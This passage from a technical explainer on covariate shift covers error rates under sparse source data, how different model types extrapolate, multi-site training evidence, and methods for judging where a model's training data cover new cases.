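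With 1,000 cases spread evenly between 0 and 1, log n is 6.9 and the best window has t = (6.9/2,000)^(1/3) ≈ 0.15. Where the cases are one-eighth as dense, t is 0.30. An eightfold drop in density therefore doubles the error bound, as it does between ages 60 and 90 in the hospital example.

A moving average with a single window width cannot achieve this rate everywhere, because the best width depends on the density. Least squares adapts to the density without tuning. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov also proved that no other method has a better rate for all functions of bounded slope.

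### From one point to a whole target

To get the average squared error in a target, one squares the local error and weights it by the target's density q(x). The result is at most a constant times

(log n / n)^(2/3) · ∫ q(x)/p(x)^(2/3) dx

If the integral is finite, the error shrinks as fast as it would with training data from the target domain, up to logarithmic factors. The integral is large when the target has many cases where the source has few.

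Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov give an example in which target inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and source inputs have density (α + 1)x^α. A larger α means fewer source cases near zero. About 10% of target cases lie below 0.1, compared with 1% of source cases when α = 1 and 0.01% when α = 3. The integral contains x^(−2α/3), so it is finite only if α is below 3/2.

When α is above 3/2, inputs near zero dominate the error. The error is about a = (log n / n)^(1/(α+3)) for all inputs between 0 and a. These inputs make up a fraction a of the target, so they contribute about a · a² = a³ to the average squared error. The average squared error therefore shrinks at the rate (log n / n)^(3/(α+3)), which is slower than the usual rate with exponent 2/3. Ignoring logarithms, reducing the bound on the squared error to a quarter takes 8 times as many source cases when α is below 3/2,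 but 16 times as many when α = 3.

If the source has no cases in part of the target's range, more data from the same source will not reduce the error there.

### More inputs

Halving the typical distance between neighbouring cases takes twice as many cases on a line, four times as many on a plane, and 2^d times as many with d inputs. Halving the error takes 2^(d+2) times as many, because the window of cases used for each prediction must be half as wide in every direction and also contain four times as many cases to halve the random error. This agrees with the best rate that Zamolodtchikov (2026) gives in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* for functions of bounded slope with d inputs, which is a squared error proportional to n^(−2/(2+d)).

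| Number of inputs | Data needed to halve the spacing | Data needed to halve the error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 128 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 4,096 times |

Neural networks face a similar problem. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce y = x² between −3 and 3. The networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged, so their predictions consist of straight pieces joined at bends. Raising the number of evenly spaced training points from 5 to 150 increased the number of useful bends only from 10 to 12, but reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data mostly improved the positions of the bends. With d inputs, halving the width of the pieces in every direction takes 2^d times as many pieces, and the network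 needs data to place each one.

Real inputs rarely fill the available space. Height, weight and waist size are three measurements, but most people's values lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions. In *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025) studied target data that lie near a d-dimensional surface within the D-dimensional space of the source data. For functions of bounded slope, n source cases then reduce error about as much as n^((2+d)/(2+D)) target cases, ignoring constants. If the source has ten dimensions and the target two, a million source cases reduce error about as much as a hundred target cases, because so few of them lie close to the target's surface.

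### The transfer exponent and its replacement

The *transfer exponent* summarises how badly a source covers a target. Kpotufe and Martinet introduced it for classification. A source and target have transfer exponent γ if there is a constant C, above 0 and at most 1, such that every interval of half-width η up to 1 satisfies

share of source cases ≥ C · η^γ · share of target cases

An exponent of 0 means that the source's share is at least a fixed fraction of the target's everywhere. In the example with density (α + 1)x^α, the interval from 0 to η contains a share η^(α+1) of the source and η of the target. The ratio of these shares is η^α, so the exponent is α. With an exponent of 3, halving the interval reduces this ratio to an eighth of its previous value.

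The exponent depends on the worst interval, so it is infinite for many inputs that have no upper limit, such as waiting times or incomes. Zamolodtchikov replaces it with an average over the target's cases, the *transfer function* E_Q[p(X)^(−γ)]. If γ* is the largest γ for which this average is finite, the squared error with source data alone falls roughly as n^(−γ*) or n^(−2/(2+d)), whichever is slower. With one input (d = 1), the second rate is n^(−2/3), and requiring the transfer function to be finite at γ = 2/3 is the same as the earlier condition on ∫ q/p^(2/3).

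Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution, with an average of one hour at the source and two at the target. The densities are p(x) = e^(−x) and q(x) = ½e^(−x/2), and the average of e^(γx) over the target is finite only for γ below 1/2. The squared error therefore falls as n^(−1/2), instead of the n^(−2/3) it would achieve without covariate shift. If the target's average were below 1.5 hours, covariate shift would not slow the rate.

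Zamolodtchikov also found cases in which source and target data together give a better rate than either alone. The waiting times are one of them. With a million source cases and 10,000 labelled target cases, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the squared error is 0.001 for the source alone, 0.0022 for the target alone and 0.0005 for both. The source sample is much denser for short waits, but the target sample is denser beyond about 10.6 hours. A method that adjusts to the local density can use both samples where they are densest.

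### What density cannot tell

All these results are worst-case bounds. A particular function may be much easier to estimate than the hardest one with the same maximum slope, so the actual error may not double when the bound does. Nobody can convert the bounds into an error in mmHg or kilograms either, because the constants are unknown.

A correct formula can make local density much less important. If the relation is known to be a straight line, for example, every source case helps to estimate the slope, even those far from the target. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee contrast this with estimation without a formula, where source cases from a separate region have little or no value.

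The bounds also assume that P(Y|X) is the same in both domains. In the infection example, training on a million more source patients would not correct the model's predicted risks at the hospital with conditional shift, which were 10 percentage points too low.

### What four kinds of model predict beyond the data

A small experiment in *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (freerangestats.info, 2016) shows how differently models behave outside their training range. The models were trained on 100 points with x between about 1 and 100 and y = 3 + 0.3x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. They then predicted y for x up to 150, where the true average is 48.

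The straight line and the neural network continued upwards, while the random forest and the boosted trees stayed near 31. A regression tree divides the inputs into ranges and predicts the average training outcome in each. In a single tree fitted to these data, the last range began at x = 84, and the tree predicted 31 for every x above that. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) points out that such predictions cannot leave the range of the training outcomes. A random forest has the same limit, and boosted trees also predict a constant value beyond the last split.

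A Gaussian process assumes that outcomes at nearby inputs are correlated. In the usual setup, this correlation fades with distance, so predictions far from the data return to a preset value called the prior mean. *TabPFN* (2025), a statistical study of the pretrained model TabPFN v2, compares the model with a Gaussian process on 11 or 31 points between −1 and 1. Beyond the data, the Gaussian process quickly returned to its prior mean of zero, while TabPFN stayed near the last observed outcome.

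The table compares the models on the straight-line data and on y = x² with training inputs between −3 and 3. The Gaussian process entries, and the line and forest entries for the curved data, follow from how these models work.

| Model | Straight-line data at x = 150 (true value 48) | Curved data at x = 6 (true value 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | About 48 | 3 |
| Random forest | About 31 | At most 9 |
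| Gaussian process | Returns towards its prior mean | Returns towards its prior mean |
| Neural network | Continues upwards | About 27 with ReLU units |

The line predicts well on the first dataset because the true relationship is linear. Its uncertainty, from the usual regression formula, is 0.20 at x = 100 and only 0.36 at x = 150. On the curved data, the best-fitting line is flat at 3, the average outcome. Adding x² as an input would make the prediction at x = 6 correct, but the training data may not show that x² is needed, because a curve and a line can be almost the same over a short range.

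*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that networks with ReLU units become linear along any direction from the origin almost as soon as they leave the training range. For y = x², the slope at the edge of the data is about 6, so the prediction continues as 6x − 9. Rocha and colleagues found that a network with sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, followed the curve better up to x = 6, but at x = 200 it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A ReLU network can extrapolate y = |x| almost perfectly because this function consists of two straight pieces and the training data contain the bend between them.

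With images and text, networks often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to move towards a constant, usually close to the one that minimises the average training loss. For squared error, that constant is the mean of the training targets. They found this pattern on eight datasets, with two types of network and three loss functions, with exceptions such as images altered on purpose to fool the network.

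They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's fixed terms determine most of the output. Rocha and colleagues suggest that both patterns are real. Networks that rescale their internal signals or limit their outputs tend towards a constant, while simple regression networks with few inputs and no such limits continue along a slope. They consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to question a plausible average than an absurdly large number. A constant prediction also gives a negative R² wherever it differs from the target's average.

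Wide prediction intervals can warn a user that a prediction is unreliable, but not every method provides them. In the TabPFN experiment with 31 points from a quadratic curve, the intervals should have contained 95% of new outcomes. Outside the training range, the Gaussian process's intervals contained 8%, while TabPFN's, which were about six times as wide, contained 68%. Inside the range, the figures were 86% for the Gaussian process and 94% for TabPFN.

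### Is extrapolation a yes-or-no property?

With one input, extrapolation seems to mean predicting for a value larger or smaller than any in the training data. Its meaning is less clear with many inputs. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) contrasts two definitions. Under one, a model extrapolates when new cases lie outside the support of the training distribution, the region where training cases can occur. Under the other, it extrapolates when they lie outside the convex hull of the training set, which contains every weighted average of the training cases.

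The definitions can give different results. If a hospital treats only children and people over 70, a 40-year-old is outside the support of its patients' ages but inside their convex hull. A normal distribution has no limits, so every value is inside its support, however far it is from the data.

In many dimensions, the convex hull of the training data excludes most new cases, even when they come from the same population. Suppose a hospital provides 1,000 training patients with independent, continuous measurements. A new patient from that hospital has a 2 in 1,001 chance of having the highest or lowest value of any one measurement. The chance that all d measurements fall within their training ranges is (999/1,001)^d, which is 82% for 100 measurements and 14% for 1,000. With 1,000 measurements, at least 86% of new patients would therefore be outside the convex hull.

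Error also depends on which inputs differ from the training data. A network built to give the same answer for rotated images can handle any rotation but may still fail on darker images. An extreme input value is harmless if that input has no effect on the outcome and the model ignores it. The predictions of Kang and colleagues' networks moved gradually towards a constant as images became less familiar, with no sharp boundary. It is therefore more useful to treat extrapolation as a matter of degree and to measure, case by case, how well the training data cover the inputs that affect the predictions.

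### More cases per site or more sites

Collecting eight times as many cases at the same hospitals halves the error bound for the kinds of patients those hospitals already see, but doesn't reduce it for kinds they never see. Data from a new hospital can cover those patients, and can also show whether the relation between inputs and outcome differs between hospitals.

In *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms*, Duta, Kariuki and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of adding sites, using data from 5,108 people in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. Their models used eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had bitten their tongue during an episode, to predict a diagnosis of epilepsy with convulsions. The team started with one site and added the others one at a time, in every possible order.

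As the number of training sites rose from one to four, the median AUC at the training sites fell from 0.94 to 0.93, a change small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.06). At the sites left out, it rose from 0.90 to 0.92 (p < 0.01). Adding sites also added people, so either could explain the gain. Comparing models trained on 700 people from one site with models trained on 175 from each of four could separate the two effects. Diversity probably explains most of the gain, because a thousand people are usually enough to fit a simple model with eight yes-or-no inputs. The logistic regression weights for six of the eight questions were positive at some sites and negative at others, which also suggests that the sites differ.

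Comparing models at the same site gives a more encouraging picture than comparing internal with external scores. All figures below are median AUCs.

| Site | Local model, tested here | Model from the other four sites, tested here | Local model, tested at the other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agincourt, South Africa | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Ifakara, Tanzania | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Iganga, Uganda | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
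| Kilifi, Kenya | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Kintampo, Ghana | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The models from four other sites ranked patients about as well as the local ones. The single-site models from Ifakara and Kintampo scored higher at other sites than at their own, mainly because patients at some of those sites were easier to classify. The Kilifi model scored 0.84, lower than every local model, so it did fail to transfer. Duta and colleagues also found that the best diagnostic threshold differed between sites.

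Training on more sites does not always improve a model. In *CFC26*, Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues (2026) tested networks that count salmon in sonar videos from eleven locations on nine rivers. They compared networks trained on all the locations, on all except the test location, and on the test location alone. In the first two cases, each training location supplied 10,000 video frames. The scores below are the total counting error divided by the true number of crossings, so 0 is perfect.

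| Test location | Clips in the dataset | Trained on all locations | Trained on the other ten | Trained on this location only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klamath | 2,350 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Elwha | 264 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Mad | 182 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Eel | 27 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Nanaimo | 21 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Dungeness | 6 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

At Nanaimo, which has few clips, data from other locations were much more useful than local data alone. At Klamath, which has more than half of all the clips, adding data from other locations still reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.05. At the Eel River, the fish are small and the sonar range is long, and the error was high even with local training data.

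Van Horn and colleagues emphasise one exception, Dungeness. A network trained only on the five locations from an earlier version of the dataset had an error of about 0.20 there, compared with 0.80 after training on all ten other locations. One of the five, Elwha, is close to Dungeness, and the team suggests that data from more distant rivers weakened the useful signal from Elwha.

Local effective sample size cannot explain such a loss. Adding distant cases increases n but proportionally reduces the density p(x) near the target, so n·p(x) stays the same. A method that used only nearby cases would be unaffected. But a neural network fits one set of weights to all its data, so examples from distant rivers can change its predictions for Dungeness.

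The evidence for this is weak, because the whole dataset contains only eight fish tracks from Dungeness. Four mistakes in five crossings would give an error of 0.80, and one mistake would give 0.20. Van Horn and colleagues trained each network only once, so the difference could also come from chance in training. The broader training set did no better at the Mad and Eel rivers, where its errors were 0.80 and 1.00, compared with about 0.73 and 1.0 for the narrower set.

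### Sparse and clustered test cases

Dungeness shows that a test with very few cases can establish little. Small tests also tend to miss rare groups. Suppose a model's mean squared error is 100 for most patients but 1,000 for a group that makes up 5% of the target population. The overall error is 145, but a random test of 20 patients has a 36% chance of including nobody from this group and giving an estimate of around 100.

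The estimated error is too low when test cases are concentrated in the same places as training cases, as with random folds of clustered map points. In the earlier example with α = 1, the bound on the squared error at x, excluding outcome noise, is proportional to x^(−2/3). This factor averages 3 over the uniform target but only 1.5 over test cases distributed like the source. A test on such cases would therefore show half the error, even though covariate shift does not slow the rate of convergence in this example.

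Weighting can correct for uneven test cases if one knows how common each kind of case is in the target. Each test case gets a weight w(x), its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the test, and the estimated error is

Σ w(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)

Suppose 20% of patients in the target domain are over 65, but only 5 of the 100 test patients are. If the mean squared error is 400 for older patients and 100 for the rest, the unweighted estimate is about 115, while the true value is 160. Weights of 4 for the older patients and 0.84 for the others correct this bias on average, but the estimate then depends heavily on five people. A common formula for the effective number of cases, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 68 instead of 100.

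Clustered test cases also contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If 100 test fields are split evenly among ten villages, and the squared errors of fields in the same village have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average squared error is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as for independent fields. The 100 fields therefore give an estimate about as precise as 18 independent fields would. If the villages are a random sample from the target, the estimate is still right on average, but a confidence interval that treats the fields as independent will be much too narrow.

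When the target has inputs but no outcomes, one can estimate the model's error there by matching each target case to the most similar source case held out of the fitting. The estimate is the average, over all target cases, of the model's squared error on the matched source case. *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* (Viel, 2026) proved how fast estimates of this kind improve with more data if P(Y|X) is the same in both domains. The result allows the target to have more extreme inputs than the source, up to a limit. The waiting times that averaged one hour at the source and two at the target are just beyond that limit.

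Viel's estimator sets the value to zero when the nearest source case is too far away. In an estimate of prediction error, this would count the patients least similar to the source cases as perfectly predicted. It is better to leave these patients out of the average and report their number.

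## Checking which target cases the training data cover

A new site usually has inputs long before it has outcomes. A hospital already knows its patients' ages and heart rates when it considers a model, and satellites photograph a field before anyone weighs the harvest. The site can use these inputs alone to find target cases that are unlike the training data. At the aortic-valve hospitals, prediction error was higher for such patients. However, it is difficult to decide how much difference is too much.

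### The dissimilarity index

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into Unknown Space*, proposed an answer for environmental maps that can also be used for patients or other cases. They measure how far each target case is from the training data and compare this with the distances that the model faced in cross-validation:

1. Scale each input by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation.
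2. Multiply each scaled input by its importance in the model. For a random forest, this can be the increase in squared error when the input's values are shuffled.
3. Find the straight-line distance from each target case to its nearest training case.
4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training cases. The result is the *dissimilarity index*.
5. Calculate the index for each training case too, but measure to the nearest training case in a different cross-validation fold.
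6. Set a threshold near the top of the values from step 5. Target cases at or below it form the area of applicability.

The weights scale the difference in each variable by how much the model uses that variable. If age has a weight of 3 and heart rate a weight of 4, two patients who differ by one standard deviation in both are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart. If the model ignores heart rate, that weight is 0 and the patients are 3 apart.

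Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training cases' values. The CAST package now uses the largest value that isn't an outlier, where an outlier is more than 1.5 interquartile ranges (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) above the 75th percentile.

### Six training patients and four new ones

Suppose three hospitals each supply two training patients, aged 40 and 44 at the first hospital, 58 and 62 at the second, and 76 and 80 at the third. Age is the model's only input, so scaling and weighting multiply every distance by the same number, which cancels in step 4. We can therefore measure distances in years. The average distance across the 15 pairs of patients is 20 years.

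If every patient is a separate fold, the nearest patient in another fold is always 4 years away, so the index is 4/20 = 0.2 for everyone. If every hospital is a fold, the nearest patient at another hospital is 14 or 18 years away, so the index is 0.7 or 0.9. Under both rules, the threshold is 0.2 with patient folds and 0.9 with hospital folds.

| Age of new patient | Distance to nearest training patient | Dissimilarity index | Covered with single-patient folds? | Covered with hospital folds? | Training patients within 18 years |
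|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 3 years | 0.15 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 51 | 7 years | 0.35 | No | Yes | 4 |
| 90 | 10 years | 0.50 | No | Yes | 2 |
| 100 | 20 years | 1.00 | No | No | 0 |

When each fold is a hospital, the 90-year-old counts as covered even though no training patient is older than 80. This is defensible because, when cross-validation left out the third hospital, the model similarly had to predict for an 80-year-old after training on patients no older than 62.

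### Why the threshold depends on the folds

Each threshold in the example is correct for the error measured with the same folds. Single-patient folds test the model only on people within 4 years of a training patient, so their error estimate applies only to such people. Hospital folds usually give a larger error, which applies to a wider range of patients. It is a mistake to report the smaller error from single-patient folds as if it applied to that wider range.

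Meyer and Pebesma showed this with an artificial variable calculated from climate data for all of Europe, so they knew its true value everywhere. They trained a random forest on 500 points in 50 clusters. Random folds gave an estimated error of 0.021, and the true error inside the corresponding area was 0.024. Leaving out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039 and a considerably larger area, where the true error was 0.043.

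The agreement is less close in a software tutorial by Meyer, *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models*, which repeats the exercise with 75 points at 15 locations. Inside the area, the true error was 33% above the cross-validation error with cluster folds (3,309 against 2,495) and 48% above it with random folds (1,365 against 921). Part of the gap arises because the software averages the root mean squared errors of the folds, which gives a lower figure than pooling the squared errors first. The index still separated good from bad predictions, since errors outside each area were about three times as large as those inside.

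For clustered map data, distance-matched folds are a sensible basis for the threshold because they imitate the distances in the target.

### How the 95% threshold was chosen

The 95% rule comes from 972 simulations in which Meyer and Pebesma tested six thresholds. They created 81 artificial variables from European climate data and sampled each one three times at each of four sizes (25, 50, 75 and 100 random points). With the 95% threshold, the true error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average.

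In one of these simulations, with 50 training points and a variable between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. Across the map, the index had a correlation of 0.71 with the absolute error, compared with 0.62 when all inputs had equal weight. The spread of predictions among the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not match the pattern of errors. This makes sense because trees that have no data for a region can all give a similar wrong answer.

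These conditions favoured the index. The artificial variable was an exact function of the climate inputs, with no noise or missing drivers, so most errors came from gaps in the training data. Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to be less closely related to the error where the inputs predict the outcome poorly.

The result also depends on the scale chosen for each variable. Replacing income with its logarithm does not change how a random forest can divide people into groups, but it changes the distances between them and therefore who is covered. A high index does not prove that a prediction is bad, because a straight-line relation may continue far beyond the data, but nobody can tell from the inputs alone whether it does.

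### When one training case makes an area look covered

The index uses only the nearest training case, so a single unusual case can make the whole region around it appear well covered. Suppose the third hospital in the example also supplied one patient aged 100. A new patient aged 101 would then be only a year from the nearest training case and have an index of 0.04, although the training data include just one person of about that age.

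*Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that counts the training cases within the threshold distance of each target case. This count, called the local point density, is a practical counterpart of the local effective sample size, n·p(x), based on the inputs that affect the model's predictions. A count of zero means the case is outside the area of applicability. In the example, CAST's rule would still set the limit at 18 years after the 100-year-old joined, because that patient's distance of 38 years to another hospital is an outlier. The 101-year-old would then have a count of 1, compared with 4 for the patients aged 47 and 51.

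The analyst can also use either measure to estimate the error for each target case. To do this, the analyst sorts the cross-validated training cases by index or count, calculates the error in a moving window, and fits a curve to the results. The curve is constrained so that the error can only rise with the index or fall with the count. Meyer and colleagues suggest repeating the cross-validation with folds of different sizes, from three large clusters of similar inputs down to single cases, so that the curve covers a wide range of distances. The analyst must then recalculate the threshold, because the model has been tested on less familiar cases.

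Schumacher and colleagues compared the two curves with the true errors of a random forest, again using an artificial variable for Europe. They trained the forest on 100 points, either spread at random or grouped in ten clusters. The last two columns show how well the predicted errors matched the true ones inside the area.

| Training points | Cross-validation error | True error inside the area | Average count | R² using the index | R² using the count |
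|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.054 | 0.044 | 18 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Clustered | 0.105 | 0.078 | 31 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The count predicted the error better in both designs, especially with clustered points. Places with low counts had errors above the cross-validation average even though they were inside the area. The comparison used only one artificial variable and two sets of training points, so the advantage could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Estimates based on the count also greatly overstated the error in some parts of the clustered map.

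Counts from different models are not comparable. The clustered design had the higher average count but also the larger error, probably because its higher threshold (0.77 against 0.41) allowed less similar points to count as neighbours.

Schumacher and colleagues mapped the number of plant species across South America from 703 survey plots. Much of the western Amazon had a low index but also a low count, so the predictions there relied on very few similar plots. Without a complete survey, nobody can check whether those predictions are less accurate, but the low counts show where new plots would be most useful.

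### Grain forecasts moved between countries

Real data provide a harder test because sites also differ in ways the models' inputs don't capture. Davenport and colleagues trained maize models in some African countries, tested them in others, and calculated the dissimilarity index. They report that forecasts were more accurate where the index was lower, meaning that conditions were more like those in the training data.

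The support for this is weak. The paper's main analysis of the index includes only districts where the average error was at most 45%, which removes the failures that the index is supposed to predict. It also shows only eight of the 16 possible combinations of training and test countries, those in which error fell as rainfall rose, as the team had expected. The trend lines relate error to rainfall, and the paper gives no correlation between error and the index.

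A fair test would include every district and compare the error inside the area of applicability with the error outside it. The difference could well be small, because the index gives the most weight to the models' most important inputs. These were the share of cropland and two soil properties, which do not change from year to year, so the index may be a poor measure of whether a season's weather was unusual.

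### Predicting a loss of accuracy in heart ultrasound

In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026), Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues tried to predict the loss of accuracy directly. They trained neural networks to outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in ultrasound images from five datasets, then tested the networks on those datasets and a sixth. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared with the expert's outline divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

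The networks scored between 0.89 and 0.93 on their own datasets but as low as 0.51 on others. Elyasi and colleagues then fitted a second model to predict the drop for each image from measurements such as texture, sharpness and distance from the source images. They tested this second model by leaving out datasets:

| Left out of the fitting | R² for the drop in Dice | Average error of the predicted drop |
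|---|---|---|
| All transfers to one target dataset | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| All transfers from one source dataset | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The most useful predictor was an image's distance from its nearest neighbours in the source dataset, which supports the idea behind the dissimilarity index. The ventricle's position in the image was also important, but measuring it requires outlining the ventricle. When the team removed all measurements that depended on the ventricle or on the fan-shaped field of view, R² for unseen pairs of datasets fell from about 0.61 to between 0.42 and 0.48.

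These scores are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best score from several combinations of inputs and models tried on the same test. The method also needs labelled results from earlier transfers, which few hospitals have.

Elyasi and colleagues also compared whole datasets. They used features from inside the segmentation networks to measure the distance between each pair of datasets, and found a correlation of −0.94 between this distance and the pair's average Dice score. However, there were only 15 pairs from six datasets, and the correlation was substantially weaker without the CAMUS dataset.

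A single distance between two datasets is also limited because it is the same in both directions, while the loss of accuracy may differ. The network trained on CAMUS scored 0.51 on EchoNet-Dynamic, and the one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.79 on CAMUS. The team averaged the two directions, which hides this difference.

### Estimating accuracy from a classifier's confidence

Another group of methods uses the model's outputs instead of distances between inputs. Most classifiers assign a probability to each class, and the highest of these is the model's confidence in its prediction. If confidence matched how often the model is correct, the average confidence over the target cases would equal the model's accuracy on them. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so this average usually overestimates their accuracy.

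Garg and colleagues correct for this with a threshold. Suppose a model is right for 80% of held-out source cases, and its confidence is above 0.7 for 80% of all those cases, right or wrong. If only 60% of target cases have a confidence above 0.7, the method estimates the target accuracy at 60%. In tests on images and text, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the source threshold also works in the target.

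A single threshold can fail when some classes are rare, because models are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the confidence separately for each predicted class and averages several versions of the estimate. The resulting tool, MOVAL, estimated accuracy with an average error of 3.09 percentage points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. Its F1 estimates were much less reliable, with an average error of 14.8 points, down from 20.6.

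Most of this evidence comes from artificial changes to images, such as added blur or noise. Only seven of the 197 shifts in the classification tests used datasets from other institutions, and all seven datasets contained photographs of skin lesions. Large changes in the mix of classes also caused problems. When the target contained only the two rarest classes of one dataset, the class-by-class adjustment reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for most decisions.

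Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in scanners and imaging protocols. They advise users to check that labels mean the same thing in both domains and that patients come from similar populations. If the shift is severe, they also advise checking a small labelled sample.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

One can also train several models and count how often they agree, which requires no labels. *Agreement-on-the-line* is the observation that agreement in the source and in the target often lie close to a straight line, and that accuracy follows nearly the same line. In an invented example, one pair of models agrees on 90% of source cases and 80% of target cases, and another on 80% and 65%. The line through these points is

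target = 1.5 × source − 0.55

A model with 86% accuracy in the source would then have an estimated target accuracy of 1.5 × 0.86 − 0.55 = 0.74, or 74%.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies this to large pretrained networks fine-tuned for particular tasks. On four image datasets, the estimates were wrong by 2% to 15% of the true accuracy, slightly better than the 3% to 16% from Garg and colleagues' threshold. For three of the datasets, these figures leave out shifts where agreement in the source was only weakly correlated with agreement in the target. Users can apply the same filter, because measuring agreement doesn't require labels, but they would then have no estimate for the shifts it removes.

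### Shifts that leave the inputs unchanged

None of these methods can detect a conditional shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. In the infection example, the model predicted a 60% risk for the half of patients with a cough and 20% for the rest, so classifying everyone with a cough as infected was correct for 70% of source patients. Suppose half of the patients at a new hospital also have a cough, but all of them are vaccinated and nobody records it. Only 40% of those with a cough are infected, while the rate among the others is still 20%.

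| Check | Source hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a cough | 50% | 50% |
| Distance to the nearest training patient | 0 | 0 |
| Model's average confidence | 70% | 70% |
| True accuracy | 70% | 60% |

Every new patient has hundreds of identical training patients, so the dissimilarity index is zero for all of them. The model's confidence is the same as before because it receives the same inputs. Other models trained at the source would also agree with each other exactly as often as they did there. None of these checks detects that accuracy has fallen by 10 percentage points.

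Something similar happened at the flux towers, where error rose in later years although the inputs had changed little.

Only outcomes from the target can reveal such a shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates how many target labels are needed for the demanding task of giving each case a short list of possible classes that is reliable for every class. If the shift can take any form, source labels and target inputs are not enough to construct such lists, but a labelled target sample is. Halving the acceptable margin of error takes about four times as many labels.

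## Correcting, retraining or replacing a model at a new site

A new site's options for dealing with a poor model depend mainly on how many of its own outcomes it has. With none, it can make its measurements comparable with the source's, refit the model to source cases that resemble its own, or decline to predict. With a few, it can correct predictions that are too high or too low on average, and with larger samples it can change more of the model.

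### Repairs that need no outcomes

The simplest repair is to make the inputs mean the same thing at both sites. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, had to do this for a score based on US school surveys from 2015 to 2023. They kept 14 questions, on subjects such as sleep, bullying and smoking, that had a comparable meaning in every survey, and reduced nearly all the answers to "yes", "no" or "missing". They fixed these rules before testing the score on the later surveys, so they couldn't choose the version that worked best. Simplifying the answers loses detail, so a student who smoked on one day now counts the same as a daily smoker.

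If P(Y|X) is the same in both domains and only the mix of cases differs, the analyst can refit the model with *importance weights*. Each source case gets the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

where q(x) and p(x) are the densities of its inputs in the target and the source. The new model minimises Σ w(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))². On average, the weighted loss of a given model in the source equals its unweighted loss in the target, as long as the source includes every kind of case that occurs in the target. The weights can again come from a classifier's estimate π(x) of the probability that a case came from the target. If its training data held equal numbers from both domains, w(x) = π(x)/(1 − π(x)).

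Reweighting the training patients to match a new site gives unstable results when some weights are large. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 training patients are over 80, but half of a new clinic's patients are. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and each of the other 990 gets 0.50/0.99 ≈ 0.51. The effective number of cases, (Σw)²/Σw², is only about 40, because ten patients have half of the total weight. When the weights average 1, the effective number equals the actual number of cases divided by the average squared weight. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the same relation to justify penalising large weights when a neural network learns them.

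Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, study a compromise that raises every weight to a power λ between 0 (ordinary fitting) and 1 (full weighting). With λ = 0.5, the weights in the example become 7.1 and 0.71. The effective number of cases rises to about 600, but the patients over 80 now carry only 9% of the total weight. The best λ is hard to know in advance because it depends on the noise, the size of the shift and how badly the model's formula fits. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the predictions from several values of λ, which in their tests often predicted better than choosing one.

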